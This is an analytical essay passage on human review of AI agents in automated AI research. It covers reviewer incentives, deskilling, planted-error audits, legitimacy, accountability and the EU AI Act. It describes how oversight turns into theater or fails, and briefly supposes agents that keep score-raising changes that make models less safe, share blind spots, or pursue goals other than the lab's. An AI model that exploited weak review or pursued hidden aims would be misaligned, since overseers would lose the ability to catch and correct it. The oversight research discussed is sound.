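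The interviews are weak evidence for any particular number because the interviewers found all five people through their own professional networks, and because agents could do far less in 2024. More recent support for the general point comes from interested parties. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, sceptics of METR's finding noted that Anthropic's spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Two of the sceptics he names work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete with Anthropic.

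Some experiments also have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell's analysis for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), compares this with a factory that makes robots. However many engineers work on it, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. In AI research, more chips let a laboratory run more series of experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each series.

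A large population of AI researchers also has to divide up the work without repeating it. Trammell argues that if the tools for doing this improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, automation could make progress accelerate as sharply as the usual economic models predict. If the tools improve more slowly, the acceleration is slower or doesn't last. He says researchers have barely studied which outcome is likely.

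Human approval is another step that must finish before the work that depends on it can start. While experiments are slow, approval takes up a small share of the total time. If faster chips shorten the experiments, that share grows, and hiring more reviewers won't make one careful reading any faster.

### Delay as the purpose

Some of the people closest to AI development want to be able to slow it down. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers wanted "the option to buy time", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier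 Lab Employee Open Letter*, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Amodei had seen little sense in the 2023 proposals for a pause, because he thought researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak models of the time. He thinks they can learn more from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would be valuable if companies used it to make their systems safer.

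The 10 human hours in the cycle are useful to someone who wants to slow AI progress, because they don't shrink as AI improves. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts the chance that AI-written software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%, but explicitly excludes anything people do to slow it. If one generation of AI took six months to build the next, and each later generation took half as long as the one before, an unlimited number would fit into a year. If people needed a month with each generation, at most 12 would fit.

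### A review step or an agreed limit

Human review is a poor way to slow AI research to give safety researchers more time. The delay depends on how busy the reviewer is and how long the report is, which have little to do with how much time safety researchers need. A company in a hurry can shorten it by hiring a second reviewer or giving the first an afternoon instead of a week. And if the reviewer reverses more good decisions than bad ones, she introduces errors that a fixed waiting period would avoid.

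In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement. He wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build others, which would allow at most four to six generations a year if each needed the help of the last. Whole teams could study the new model during that time, whereas a reviewer's delay gives other people no particular task. The limit would also apply to competitors, so a company that obeyed it wouldn't slow down alone. Outsiders could openly debate whether 60 days is enough, and they could check a date more easily than how carefully someone had read a report.

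Critics attack the proposal from both sides. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Congressman Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects in Freedom Bunker that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. Enforcement is also a problem. Amodei relies on outside evaluators working inside the companies to verify that the companies keep their commitments, but thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

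The greatest weakness of the proposed limit is that nobody has agreed to it. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown after Amodei's first essay, and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. A company can keep its own review steps without waiting for either government. A reviewer can also block a run, which a waiting period can't do, and companies did halt training in 2026. But that is a reason to keep someone who can stop the work, and it would apply even if she took only a minute to decide.

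A company that only wants more time can set its own waiting period, as Anthropic has. Anthropic's 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, and a longer wait would slow it more relative to any rival that didn't wait.

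## The claim that preserved human steps become theater

When a review step has become theater, the reviewer usually overrides nothing. She reads the summary and signs, and the project goes on as it would have without her. This is harder to spot than a reviewer overriding the AI too often, which does damage that a laboratory can measure. People who expect human judgment to become useless predict that laboratories will keep many steps that change nothing, because regulators, customers and employees like to see a person in charge.

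### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs evidence, skill, time, motive and power to improve an outcome. In the recipe project, she needs evidence besides the agents' own report, such as the raw logs or a rerun that another team controls, and the skill to recognise leaked test questions. She also needs enough time to look, and a reason to read the 300th report as closely as the first when the previous 299 were sound. Finally, she needs the power to stop the work. If the company has already reserved the chips and announced the model, her refusal may only affect who takes the blame.

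The step can be useless if any one of these is missing. If each were present in 80% of reviews, independently of the others, all five would be present in about a third.

Area chairs at ICLR, a leading AI conference, already have less time to judge each submission. They weigh the reviewers' reports and help decide what to accept. Submissions rose 59.8% from 2024 to 2025, while the number of area chairs rose only 31.9%, according to figures in Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). This increased the number of submissions per chair from 11.6 to 14.1.

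EU data protection law restricts decisions that machines make alone, and a company can't escape the restriction by adding a person who just signs off on them. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, explains that the reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the data. It calls the review "compliance theatre" when reviewers have lost that ability.

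Approval records alone can't show whether a step is theater. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on developing the language model of that name, draws on 769 task records from 56 participants. Agents often proposed the methods, while people kept most of the final decisions. The records show who decided, but not whether the project would have gone worse if the agents had decided. A reviewer who approves all 100 findings may have stopped reading, or the findings may all have been right. She may also help without rejecting anything, if engineers prepare their work more carefully because they know she will read it.

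### False assurance

A reviewer who approves everything does not change the AI's accuracy. The harm comes from the delay and from other people believing that she is checking.

Suppose engineers check the agents' findings before the reviewer does. Without her, they would catch 60 of every 100 errors and miss 40. Because they know she will check after them, they relax and catch only 30, leaving 70 for her. If she catches 20% of those, 56 errors get through, 16 more than if she weren't there. She would have to catch about 43% of the errors that reach her to make up for the engineers' lost effort.

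People who act on her approval can make a similar mistake. Suppose 5% of findings are false and the manager who signs off on large runs believes the reviewer catches 80% of the false ones. He will expect about 1% of approved findings to be false. If she approves everything, 5% of approved findings will be false, and he may skip a second test he would otherwise have ordered.

Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a related effect in people who work with an AI. A worker with limited capacity decides how much effort to put into each project. If she thinks the AI is good, she puts less effort into each and takes on more projects. A better AI improves the total result when she judges it correctly, but when she overrates it, she cuts her effort too much, and over some range a better AI makes the total worse. The engineers in the example overrate the reviewer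 in the same way.

Qi and Wang's result is mathematical, not an observation of real workers, and it depends on the mistaken belief that the reviewer's signature is a real check. If everyone knew that the signature was a formality, the engineers would have no reason to relax, but a laboratory that keeps the step for appearances has little reason to tell them.

### The price of attention

A reviewer with enough evidence, skill, time and power to catch errors can still lose the motive to look for them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, built an economic model of this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. When errors are rare, reviewers mostly check work that is already correct. The pay needed to keep them vigilant therefore rises sharply as the AI improves, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online publication.

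Suppose a careful check catches every error but takes effort the reviewer values at $50. The laboratory can't see how hard she looks, so it pays her a bonus whenever the finding she passes on is right. If she skips the check, she still gets the bonus unless the AI made a mistake. With an AI that errs 10% of the time, checking raises her chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $500 to make checking worthwhile. The minimum rises to $5,000 at an error rate of 1% and $50,000 at 0.1%. The laboratory also has to pay the bonus on every correct finding she passes on, including those the AI had already got right.

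If an undetected error costs the laboratory $1 million and the error rate is 0.1%, a careful check that takes $50 of effort saves $1,000 on average, but the laboratory would have to pay $50,000 to get it. Bastani and Cachon conclude that rational managers may then delay adopting the better AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. A laboratory that must show regulators a human reviewer could also keep one without paying her to be vigilant. Knowledge at Wharton warns that requiring a human in the loop without rethinking pay and accountability can create "the illusion of control".

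Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result. If the AI errs with probability *p*, and a reviewer who makes effort *e* catches a share *q(e)* of its errors, then

chance that the final answer is right = 1 − p(1 − q(e))

As *p* shrinks, her effort makes less difference to this number. With a simple bonus for right answers, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More complicated schemes, including ones that compare her answers with those of other reviewers, also require more pay as *p* shrinks, as long as pay depends only on which answers are right. However, the lower bound on pay that Yin and colleagues prove for such schemes grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*, so the cost might rise far more slowly than in the example.

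These models assume that reviewers care only about pay and effort, but many researchers would be ashamed to approve a false result, whatever their pay. Shame usually depends on the mistake being discovered, though, so like the bonus, it becomes a weaker motive as mistakes become rarer. Reviewers who read closely out of curiosity don't fit these models either, and a laboratory might benefit from looking for such people. According to Knowledge at Wharton, professional norms alone are unlikely to hold people's attention when the AI rarely fails.

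### Losing the skill to check

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff look for a particular kind of error with the help of an automated checker, which sometimes stops working. Staff lose 15% of their skill each period, and the organisation can pay for practice or training to replace it. Skill helps even while the checker works, but it helps less when the checker is better, so an organisation with a better checker pays for less practice.

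| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught after ten periods without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These are simulated results with illustrative parameters, not measured failure rates. Each row assumes the checker had worked for a long time before it failed. In the model, people with no training in the task would catch 12.6% of the errors, so staff who relied on the best checker are only a little better than novices when it fails.

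The model's formulas imply that, with the weakest checker working, staff skill raises the share of errors the organisation catches from about 47% to 86.8%. With the best checker working, it raises the share only from about 99.1% to 99.3%. Reviewers beside the best checker are therefore close to theater while it works, and they are a poor backup when it fails.

The loss of skill in the model doesn't come from carelessness, since the organisation foresees it and bears all the harm from missed errors. The better checker is still worth having, because over a long period that includes failures, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the weakest. But the model is a reason not to count reviewers as a backup unless someone has paid to keep them capable. In the simulation, keeping enough skill to catch at least half of the errors during any failure adds about 15%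 to costs with the best checker.

An organisation has less reason to pay when other people bear the harm. If it bears only 30% of the damage, its staff catch 23% of errors rather than 50% when the middle checker first fails. This matters for AI companies because the public bears part of the risk from a faulty model.

Gan and Gan's model covers only failures that the organisation recognises. In the simulation, staff start rebuilding their skill as soon as the automated checker fails, which is why the three organisations end up close together after ten periods. In a laboratory, a checker might fail without anyone noticing because a new kind of experiment falls outside what it can judge, and staff would then have no reason to start rebuilding their skill.

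### The colonoscopy study

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified only one study with direct evidence that experts lose skill this way. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. The Hospitalist reports that the centres introduced polyp-detecting AI at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned procedures to be done with or without it.

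The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, although the study used random assignment after the AI arrived. The season, the mix of patients or a trend already under way could have contributed to the drop. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as patients' age and sex, but they had no centres without AI for comparison. It was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates, which the researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are susceptible. Chance could produce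 the same pattern, because a centre whose rate was high by luck in the first period will tend to have a lower rate in the second.

Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People used to an on-screen prompt may look less hard without it. The researchers, quoted by HMP Global Learning Network, conclude only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection without it. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings "a reassuring signal". The Polish result is a good reason to test reviewers without their tools, but it doesn't show how much a particular laboratory's reviewers would lose.

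### Theater as a fault of design

Defenders of human review can accept all of this and reply that review becomes theater because it is badly designed. A laboratory that gives its reviewer an afternoon, no independent evidence and no reason to look hard has chosen to make her review useless. It could instead give her more time and a rerun that the agents don't control, and test whether she catches any problems.

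A laboratory can plant errors to measure a reviewer's attention and reward it. Yin and colleagues propose putting errors into a small share of the AI's outputs and paying a bonus for each one that a reviewer corrects. In the earlier example, the laboratory might plant errors in 5% of findings and pay slightly more than $1,000 per catch, whereas the old bonus had reached $50,000. A careful check would then earn the reviewer, on average, slightly more than the $50 it costs her, however rare the AI's own errors became. The laboratory would pay about $50 per finding on average, plus the cost of making the planted errors.

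The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise a planted error without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest creating these errors by either altering the AI's outputs or reusing past AI mistakes that people have corrected. They tried the scheme on survey and protein data, but they assumed how reviewers would respond to the pay rather than observing real reviewers.

Gan and Gan mainly apply their model to data labelling, where one person may handle many small items. A research lead sees far fewer findings. Gan and Gan calculate that, in their model, even a test with 100 planted errors and 100 sound cases is too small to detect one period's loss of skill. A reviewer who judged two findings a week would need almost two years to get through 200, even if all of them were test cases. The laboratory could pool results across reviewers or hold separate test sessions. But people in a test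 session know they are being tested, so the results would measure their skill more than how closely they read in routine work.

Regular practice is the usual remedy for fading skill, and US rules require it of reactor operators and airline pilots. A licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Every operator also takes an operating test each year. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Some evidence supports these rules. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flight experience was.

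Gan and Gan, who describe these rules, suggest a version for people who check AI work. Each reviewer would do a minimum amount of checking without the automated checker, take a periodic test, and return under supervision after falling below the minimum. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* includes a simpler suggestion, from a panel discussion with Cachon, to take the AI away occasionally.

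A practice rule also needs the right measure. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots did so. A laboratory could make the same mistake by counting approvals or hours of review instead of how many errors its reviewers can find unaided.

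### Errors nobody thought to plant

Gan and Gan suggest taking research analyses that people have already verified and deliberately adding sign errors, unsuitable statistical tests, and leaks between training and test data. If a reviewer catches 80% of these without rejecting much sound work, her review is not theater for errors of those kinds. Her score doesn't measure how many errors of other kinds she would catch.

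Suppose the kinds of error the laboratory plants make up 60% of the real errors. If she catches 80% of those, she catches between 48% and 88% of all real errors, depending on how many of the other kinds she catches. Planting more errors of the same kinds won't narrow that range. The laboratory doesn't know the 60% figure either, because it can't count errors that nobody has thought of.

Bonuses for finding planted errors could even make a reviewer worse at finding other errors. In Yin and colleagues' model, effort is a single quantity, so a reviewer who works harder catches more errors of every kind. But a real reviewer who earns $1,000 for finding leaked test questions may spend all her time looking for them. Planting past AI mistakes makes the test more realistic, but it leaves out the kinds that people miss, because someone caught every mistake being reused.

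A separate team could plant kinds of error that the reviewer has never seen. This would test whether her skill carries over to unfamiliar problems, which is closer to what the laboratory wants to know. The team would still have to think of the errors first. If it asked AI agents for ideas, they might leave out the errors they tend to miss, which are the ones an independent human reviewer would be most valuable for catching. *Atria Dawn* suggests that different agents may share these blind spots.

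Practice can preserve a reviewer's ability to recognise errors, but it won't help if the research has become so difficult that no person could recognise an error even with all the evidence and plenty of time. Whether a well-designed step is still theater then depends on how many of the AI's remaining mistakes a person could recognise, and testing reviewers with planted errors can't measure that.

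A laboratory can learn from mistakes that surface late. When a gain seen at small scale disappears at full scale, the laboratory can check who approved the small-scale result, what information that person had, and whether a careful reader could have seen the problem. This provides evidence about real errors rather than planted ones, but it arrives slowly, only after the laboratory has paid for the large run, and it excludes mistakes that are never discovered.

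## The reply from legitimacy and accountability

According to this reply, better judgment alone doesn't give a person or a machine the right to decide for other people. A reviewer may therefore have a reason to keep her role even when she can no longer recognise any of the AI's mistakes.

Suppose the agents in the recipe project recommend a very large training run. They estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that the resulting model will contribute to a disaster that harms a million people, and the estimate is correct. That averages out to 100 people harmed, and almost none of the people at risk work for the company or own its shares. Somebody still has to decide whether the benefits justify the risk, and whether the company may impose it on people who haven't agreed to it. Skill at estimating the risk doesn't give the agents, or the research lead, the right to accept it for everyone else.

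### Being right and being in charge

Political philosophers have long debated the similar question of whether some people ought to rule if they know better than others what the law should be. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) accepts that political decisions can be better or worse and that some people are better at making them, but he denies that this entitles those people to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

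Estlund points out that a surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from her skill. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Nobody would put a difficult operation to a vote, but that is weaker support for rule by experts than it seems.

In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with Bryan Caplan about giving economists more political power, Estlund objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If knowing best were enough to give someone the right to rule, Catholics would have that right over everyone else provided that Catholic doctrine was true. Few people accept that, and Estlund thinks the argument is no better when made for economists. Making it for AI systems doesn't improve it either.

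Estlund thinks expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. He excludes crazy or vicious views, but not views that are merely mistaken. So a citizen's reasonable doubt about the experts counts even if it is mistaken. For example, citizens could reasonably suspect that highly educated people share some unidentified bias. They could suspect the same of an AI whose maker will profit from the run it recommends, even if the AI is unbiased.

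Caplan replied, also in Cato Unbound (2006), that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He added that Estlund's test comes close to a circular defence of democracy. The objection is serious because the test's result depends on which views count as reasonable, and Estlund leaves much of that open. If an AI had publicly and correctly forecast the results of training runs for years, doubting its next forecast might no longer be reasonable, and its claim to know the facts could then pass Estlund's test. A claim to know how much risk the public should accept would be much less likely to pass, because reasonable people disagree about that even when they agree on the facts.

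*Authority and Expertise* makes a different objection to rule by experts, arguing that obeying an expert is useful only if people can identify what the expert requires more reliably than they can work out the answer themselves. Different people may also have reason to follow different experts, and then no expert has authority over all of them. If one company's AI recommends a run and another's warns against it, a citizen who can't assess the run probably can't tell which AI to trust either.

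### How accurate a legitimate procedure must be

Estlund concludes that equal influence isn't enough, and that a legitimate procedure must also have some tendency to reach good decisions. A coin toss gives everyone equal influence over the result, since no one has any, but hardly anyone would accept laws chosen that way.

Estlund's model is the jury. A jailer must not free a convicted man just because she thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict binds her even if she is right, but only because trials have features, such as evidence and cross-examination, that make them fairly good at separating the guilty from the innocent. He requires a procedure to be better than chance and the most accurate of those that reasonable people could accept, even if a more accurate one exists that they could not.

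By this standard, a group of people with public authority could keep the right to approve dangerous training runs even if an AI would make slightly better decisions. However, the standard does not justify review that is only for show, because a reviewer who approves every run does not separate good runs from bad ones.

The people who decide can also use the AI, since the objection to rule by experts is no reason to ignore what experts say about facts. Jurors listen to expert witnesses, and a public body could accept the agents' estimate of 1 in 10,000 as the best available and then decide for itself whether the risk was worth taking.

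### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher adapts Estlund's argument to computers. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them. Relying more on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even if the decisions get better.

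One of Danaher's examples is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is free shelf space. Unrelated products end up side by side, and workers need the algorithm to find anything. They know the purpose is efficiency, but no person could keep track of the details. Danaher worries that public decisions could become just as hard to follow.

Danaher considers the reply that people need to know only roughly how such a system works. They might know, for example, only that a tax audit system picks the people most likely to be evading tax. He thinks this isn't enough when the state uses force against people. In his view, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind the decision, though they don't need to understand every technical detail.

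Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both results and procedure, so a loss of understanding has to be weighed against gains such as better tax collection. He doesn't conclude that governments should give up algorithms. An algorithm might be procedurally fairer than officials who are biased against minorities, though its designers could build the same biases into it.

He also doubts that human review solves the problem. If the system's reasons are too complicated for anyone to follow, the reviewer can't assess them. If only a few specialists can follow them, the public has to rely on those specialists, which brings back rule by experts. In the recipe project, the research lead is one of the specialists, so her approval doesn't make the run any easier for the public to understand or challenge.

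*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) objects that Danaher relies too heavily on opacity. It argues that opaque government is illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms don't seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant sense. Even if that is correct, it does little to help a company that wants to defer to its agents, because the company and its managers have duties to other people and still have them when they follow advice that nobody can explain.

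### Whether an employee can speak for the public

Estlund and Danaher are discussing governments, which make rules and force people to obey them. A company that starts a training run doesn't order anyone to do anything. Companies also impose small risks on strangers all the time without asking them, as a delivery firm does to pedestrians when it sends out a van.

Applying the argument to a training run therefore requires the extra premise that imposing a grave risk on people without their consent needs the same kind of justification as giving them orders. That premise is plausible when the run could harm a million people, but not when the worst likely result is a month of wasted computing. So the argument gets stronger as the risk to outsiders grows, regardless of how hard the technical judgment is.

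Even where the premise holds, it doesn't support the usual human judgment step, in which a research lead approves a run. The public didn't choose her, can't dismiss her and probably doesn't know her name, and her employer gains if the run goes ahead. Her job lets her commit the company's money, but it gives her no more authority over the public than expertise would. Her approval doesn't express the consent of anyone outside the company, so the decision would be no less legitimate to the public if an AI replaced her.

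A legislature, or a regulator acting under a law, has a better answer because citizens can at least vote out the legislators. If Congress required the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants, that wait would have public authority that Anthropic's own 14-day wait lacks, even if the same employees carried out both. Public officials could still be ignorant or too close to the companies they regulate. But citizens could then complain that the officials were doing a public job badly, which they can't say of the research lead, who was never given one.

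### Who answers for a learning machine

Accountability is separate from the right to decide. It means someone must explain a decision, and may have to pay compensation or face punishment when it goes wrong.

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn make assigning responsibility difficult. He says a person is responsible for something only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible if the machine works as its operating manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

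A learning machine changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the lift had been adjusting its own program. In a growing class of such cases, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible, which Matthias calls the responsibility gap.

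He considers having a human expert check every decision and take responsibility for it. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to check every diagnosis, he says, nobody would need the program. This argument is too strong for AI research, where rerunning a result often takes far less work than finding it. But it applies to findings that no person could assess, because the reviewer would be taking responsibility for something she didn't control.

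The gap is also narrower than it first appears. The lift company didn't choose that particular delay, but it did choose to sell a lift that learns by trial and error and so would make some mistakes. Matthias allows that the company might have to answer for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate issue. For an AI company, it may be the main issue. Its managers can't predict which of the agents' findings will be false, but they can estimate how many will be, and they choose what to do with the findings. Even if nobody is to blame for a particular error, the company still has to explain its choices and compensate the people it harmed.

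*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal took a similar approach. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that people could travel first and apply for a reduced fare later. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It held the airline responsible for the chatbot without requiring an employee to approve each message first.

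This is a strong objection to anyone who says that accountability requires a person to review every output. The same rule could make an AI company answer for its agents' research, however few people checked it. But a rule that requires compensation after the harm works best when money can repair it. If a training run injured a million people and fair compensation was $100,000 each, the company would owe $100 billion, which very few companies could pay. The victims would also have to prove that the run caused their injuries. When victims can't rely on being compensated later, the case for making somebody answer before the run starts is much stronger.

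### Control without approving every output

Philosophers working on autonomous weapons have tried to define how much control people need to remain responsible. Li and colleagues summarise meaningful human control as having two conditions. The system must respond to human reasons (usually called tracking), and its behaviour must trace back to someone involved in its design or use who understands the system and its consequences (tracing).

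To illustrate tracking, suppose the laboratory wants cheaper training but not at the expense of safety. The agents find a change that saves compute but makes the model more willing to help attackers. They are tracking what the laboratory cares about if they drop the change because it makes the model less safe. If they would keep any change that improves the score, they are not tracking it, even if a person signs a form every week.

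Tracing requires at least one person who understands what the agents can do and what the run might cause, and who also realises that others may rightly hold her responsible. The condition isn't met if one person has the understanding and another accepts the responsibility. For example, engineers may know that the agents often miss leaked test questions but assume that the manager who signs is responsible, while the manager accepts responsibility but believes that the agents miss almost nothing.

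Neither condition requires a person to approve every finding. The people who design the system and decide where to use it can meet both in advance. This supports having well-informed people make a few decisions more than having them work through a long queue of approvals. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good decisions, since a company could have full control of its agents and still use them recklessly.

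The tracing condition gets harder to satisfy as AI improves. If no person can understand what the agents are doing, nobody can meet the condition, and the company would have to restrict what it lets the agents do. A critic could reply that it is enough to understand the agents' track record, just as a hospital director answers for surgeons whose techniques she couldn't perform. That may work for familiar tasks, but it works less well for a new kind of training run, where the agents have no track record.

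### Blame without control

A human judgment step can also make accountability worse. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person near the machine absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation behind it. Li and colleagues warn that this can happen to operators who lack adequate evidence, time and powers.

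The reviewer in the recipe project could easily end up there. Suppose her managers give her an afternoon and the agents' own report, and she approves a run that later does serious harm. Investigators find her name on the form, and the people who set the schedule and chose what evidence she saw can say that a qualified person approved the run. Without her signature, the investigators would have had to start with them.

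Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach a related conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that overseeing AI agents shouldn't be a burden on the individual user, and that the companies that build and deploy the agents share the responsibility. They found that a user's power to intervene is of little use unless she knows and sees enough to act before a small divergence becomes a serious failure.

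Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, applies this kind of criticism to the rules. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents about government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

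Green's first objection is that most evidence shows people are bad at overseeing algorithms. His second is that rules that assume effective oversight create a false sense of security and reduce the pressure on the officials who adopt an algorithm and the companies that sell it. The second objection would matter even if some overseers were good at the job.

His survey describes how Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. The county claimed that the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because its workers were willing to use their own discretion. The Supreme Courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted the use of risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges kept their discretion. In each case, the ability of workers or judges to override the algorithm helped to justify using it. If they seldom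 catch its mistakes, that justification fails, but the algorithm stays in use.

An AI company could do the same by telling the public that a person approves every large run, and a regulator might then ask for less evidence about the agents.

Green objects to using a human overseer as a substitute for evidence that a system works and for holding its makers responsible. A government could require all three, so his criticism doesn't refute the demand for accountability. His documents also concern matters such as sentencing and child welfare, where people affected by a decision at least know it was made, while people at risk from a training run may never hear about it.

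### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known law of this kind. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Li and colleagues explain that the oversight must fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, and that overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and stop it. The article generally doesn't require a person to approve each output.

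Its requirements don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Even then, Article 14 will probably not cover most AI research inside companies. The Act's high-risk category consists mainly of safety components in regulated products and a list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring and policing but not choosing a training recipe.

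Article 2 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also contains two exemptions for research. One covers AI systems that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Agents that a company also sells to customers would probably not qualify. The other covers research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The recipe project would fall under this exemption at least until the sign-off. After that, it is less clear whether the exemption applies, because a company can put a system into service by using it itself within the EU.

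Other parts of the Act impose duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. But Article 14 doesn't normally require a laboratory to have a person approve its agents' next experiment.

### Which steps the reply protects

Choosing a research question is partly a choice of aims, and the reply supports leaving that part to people. Li and colleagues similarly reserve the power to set or revise an AI system's goal for a person or institution with the authority to do so. AI agents can still forecast which questions are likely to produce useful results, and the reply doesn't justify a research lead in ignoring forecasts that are better than her own.

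The approval a large trial needs depends on what it puts at risk. If it risks only the company's money, managers have the authority to approve it and could delegate some of that authority to an AI within a fixed budget, as they do with junior staff. If it could endanger outsiders, the company needs a justification that those people could reasonably accept, which internal approval doesn't provide.

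The reply gives almost no reason to keep a human in the step of accepting a finding. Whether the 10% saving is real or comes from a bug is a question of fact, and nobody has a right to have their opinion about it prevail. A mistake could harm the public, for example if the finding concerned safety, but that is a reason to use the most reliable checker available, whether or not it is a person.

The final sign-off involves both kinds of question. An AI could judge whether the model is likely to help attackers and how likely a disaster is, while people with the authority to answer for the risk decide whether to accept it. The reply is strongest as a case for keeping that second decision with people, but when the danger falls on the public, it supports giving the decision to a public institution rather than to an employee of the company.

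Even statistical checks involve a small choice of this kind. In the recipe project, the agents kept every change that passed a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. Someone had to choose that rate, even though checking a result against it is just arithmetic. A lower threshold lets through fewer false results but rejects more real improvements, so the choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do and who would suffer it. People with the right authority could set the threshold once for a whole class of experiments and leave the agents to apply it.

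## The reply that people must keep points where they can stop and correct

A laboratory could accept that its AI judges research better than any employee and still want a person to be able to stop it. The laboratory trusts the AI because of tests and past results, which could be misleading. The AI might be less reliable on new kinds of problems, or might be pursuing something other than what the laboratory wants. A checkpoint gives people a chance to stop the AI if the laboratory has misjudged it, so it can be worth having even if it is seldom needed.

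### A reviewer who is usually wrong to stop the work

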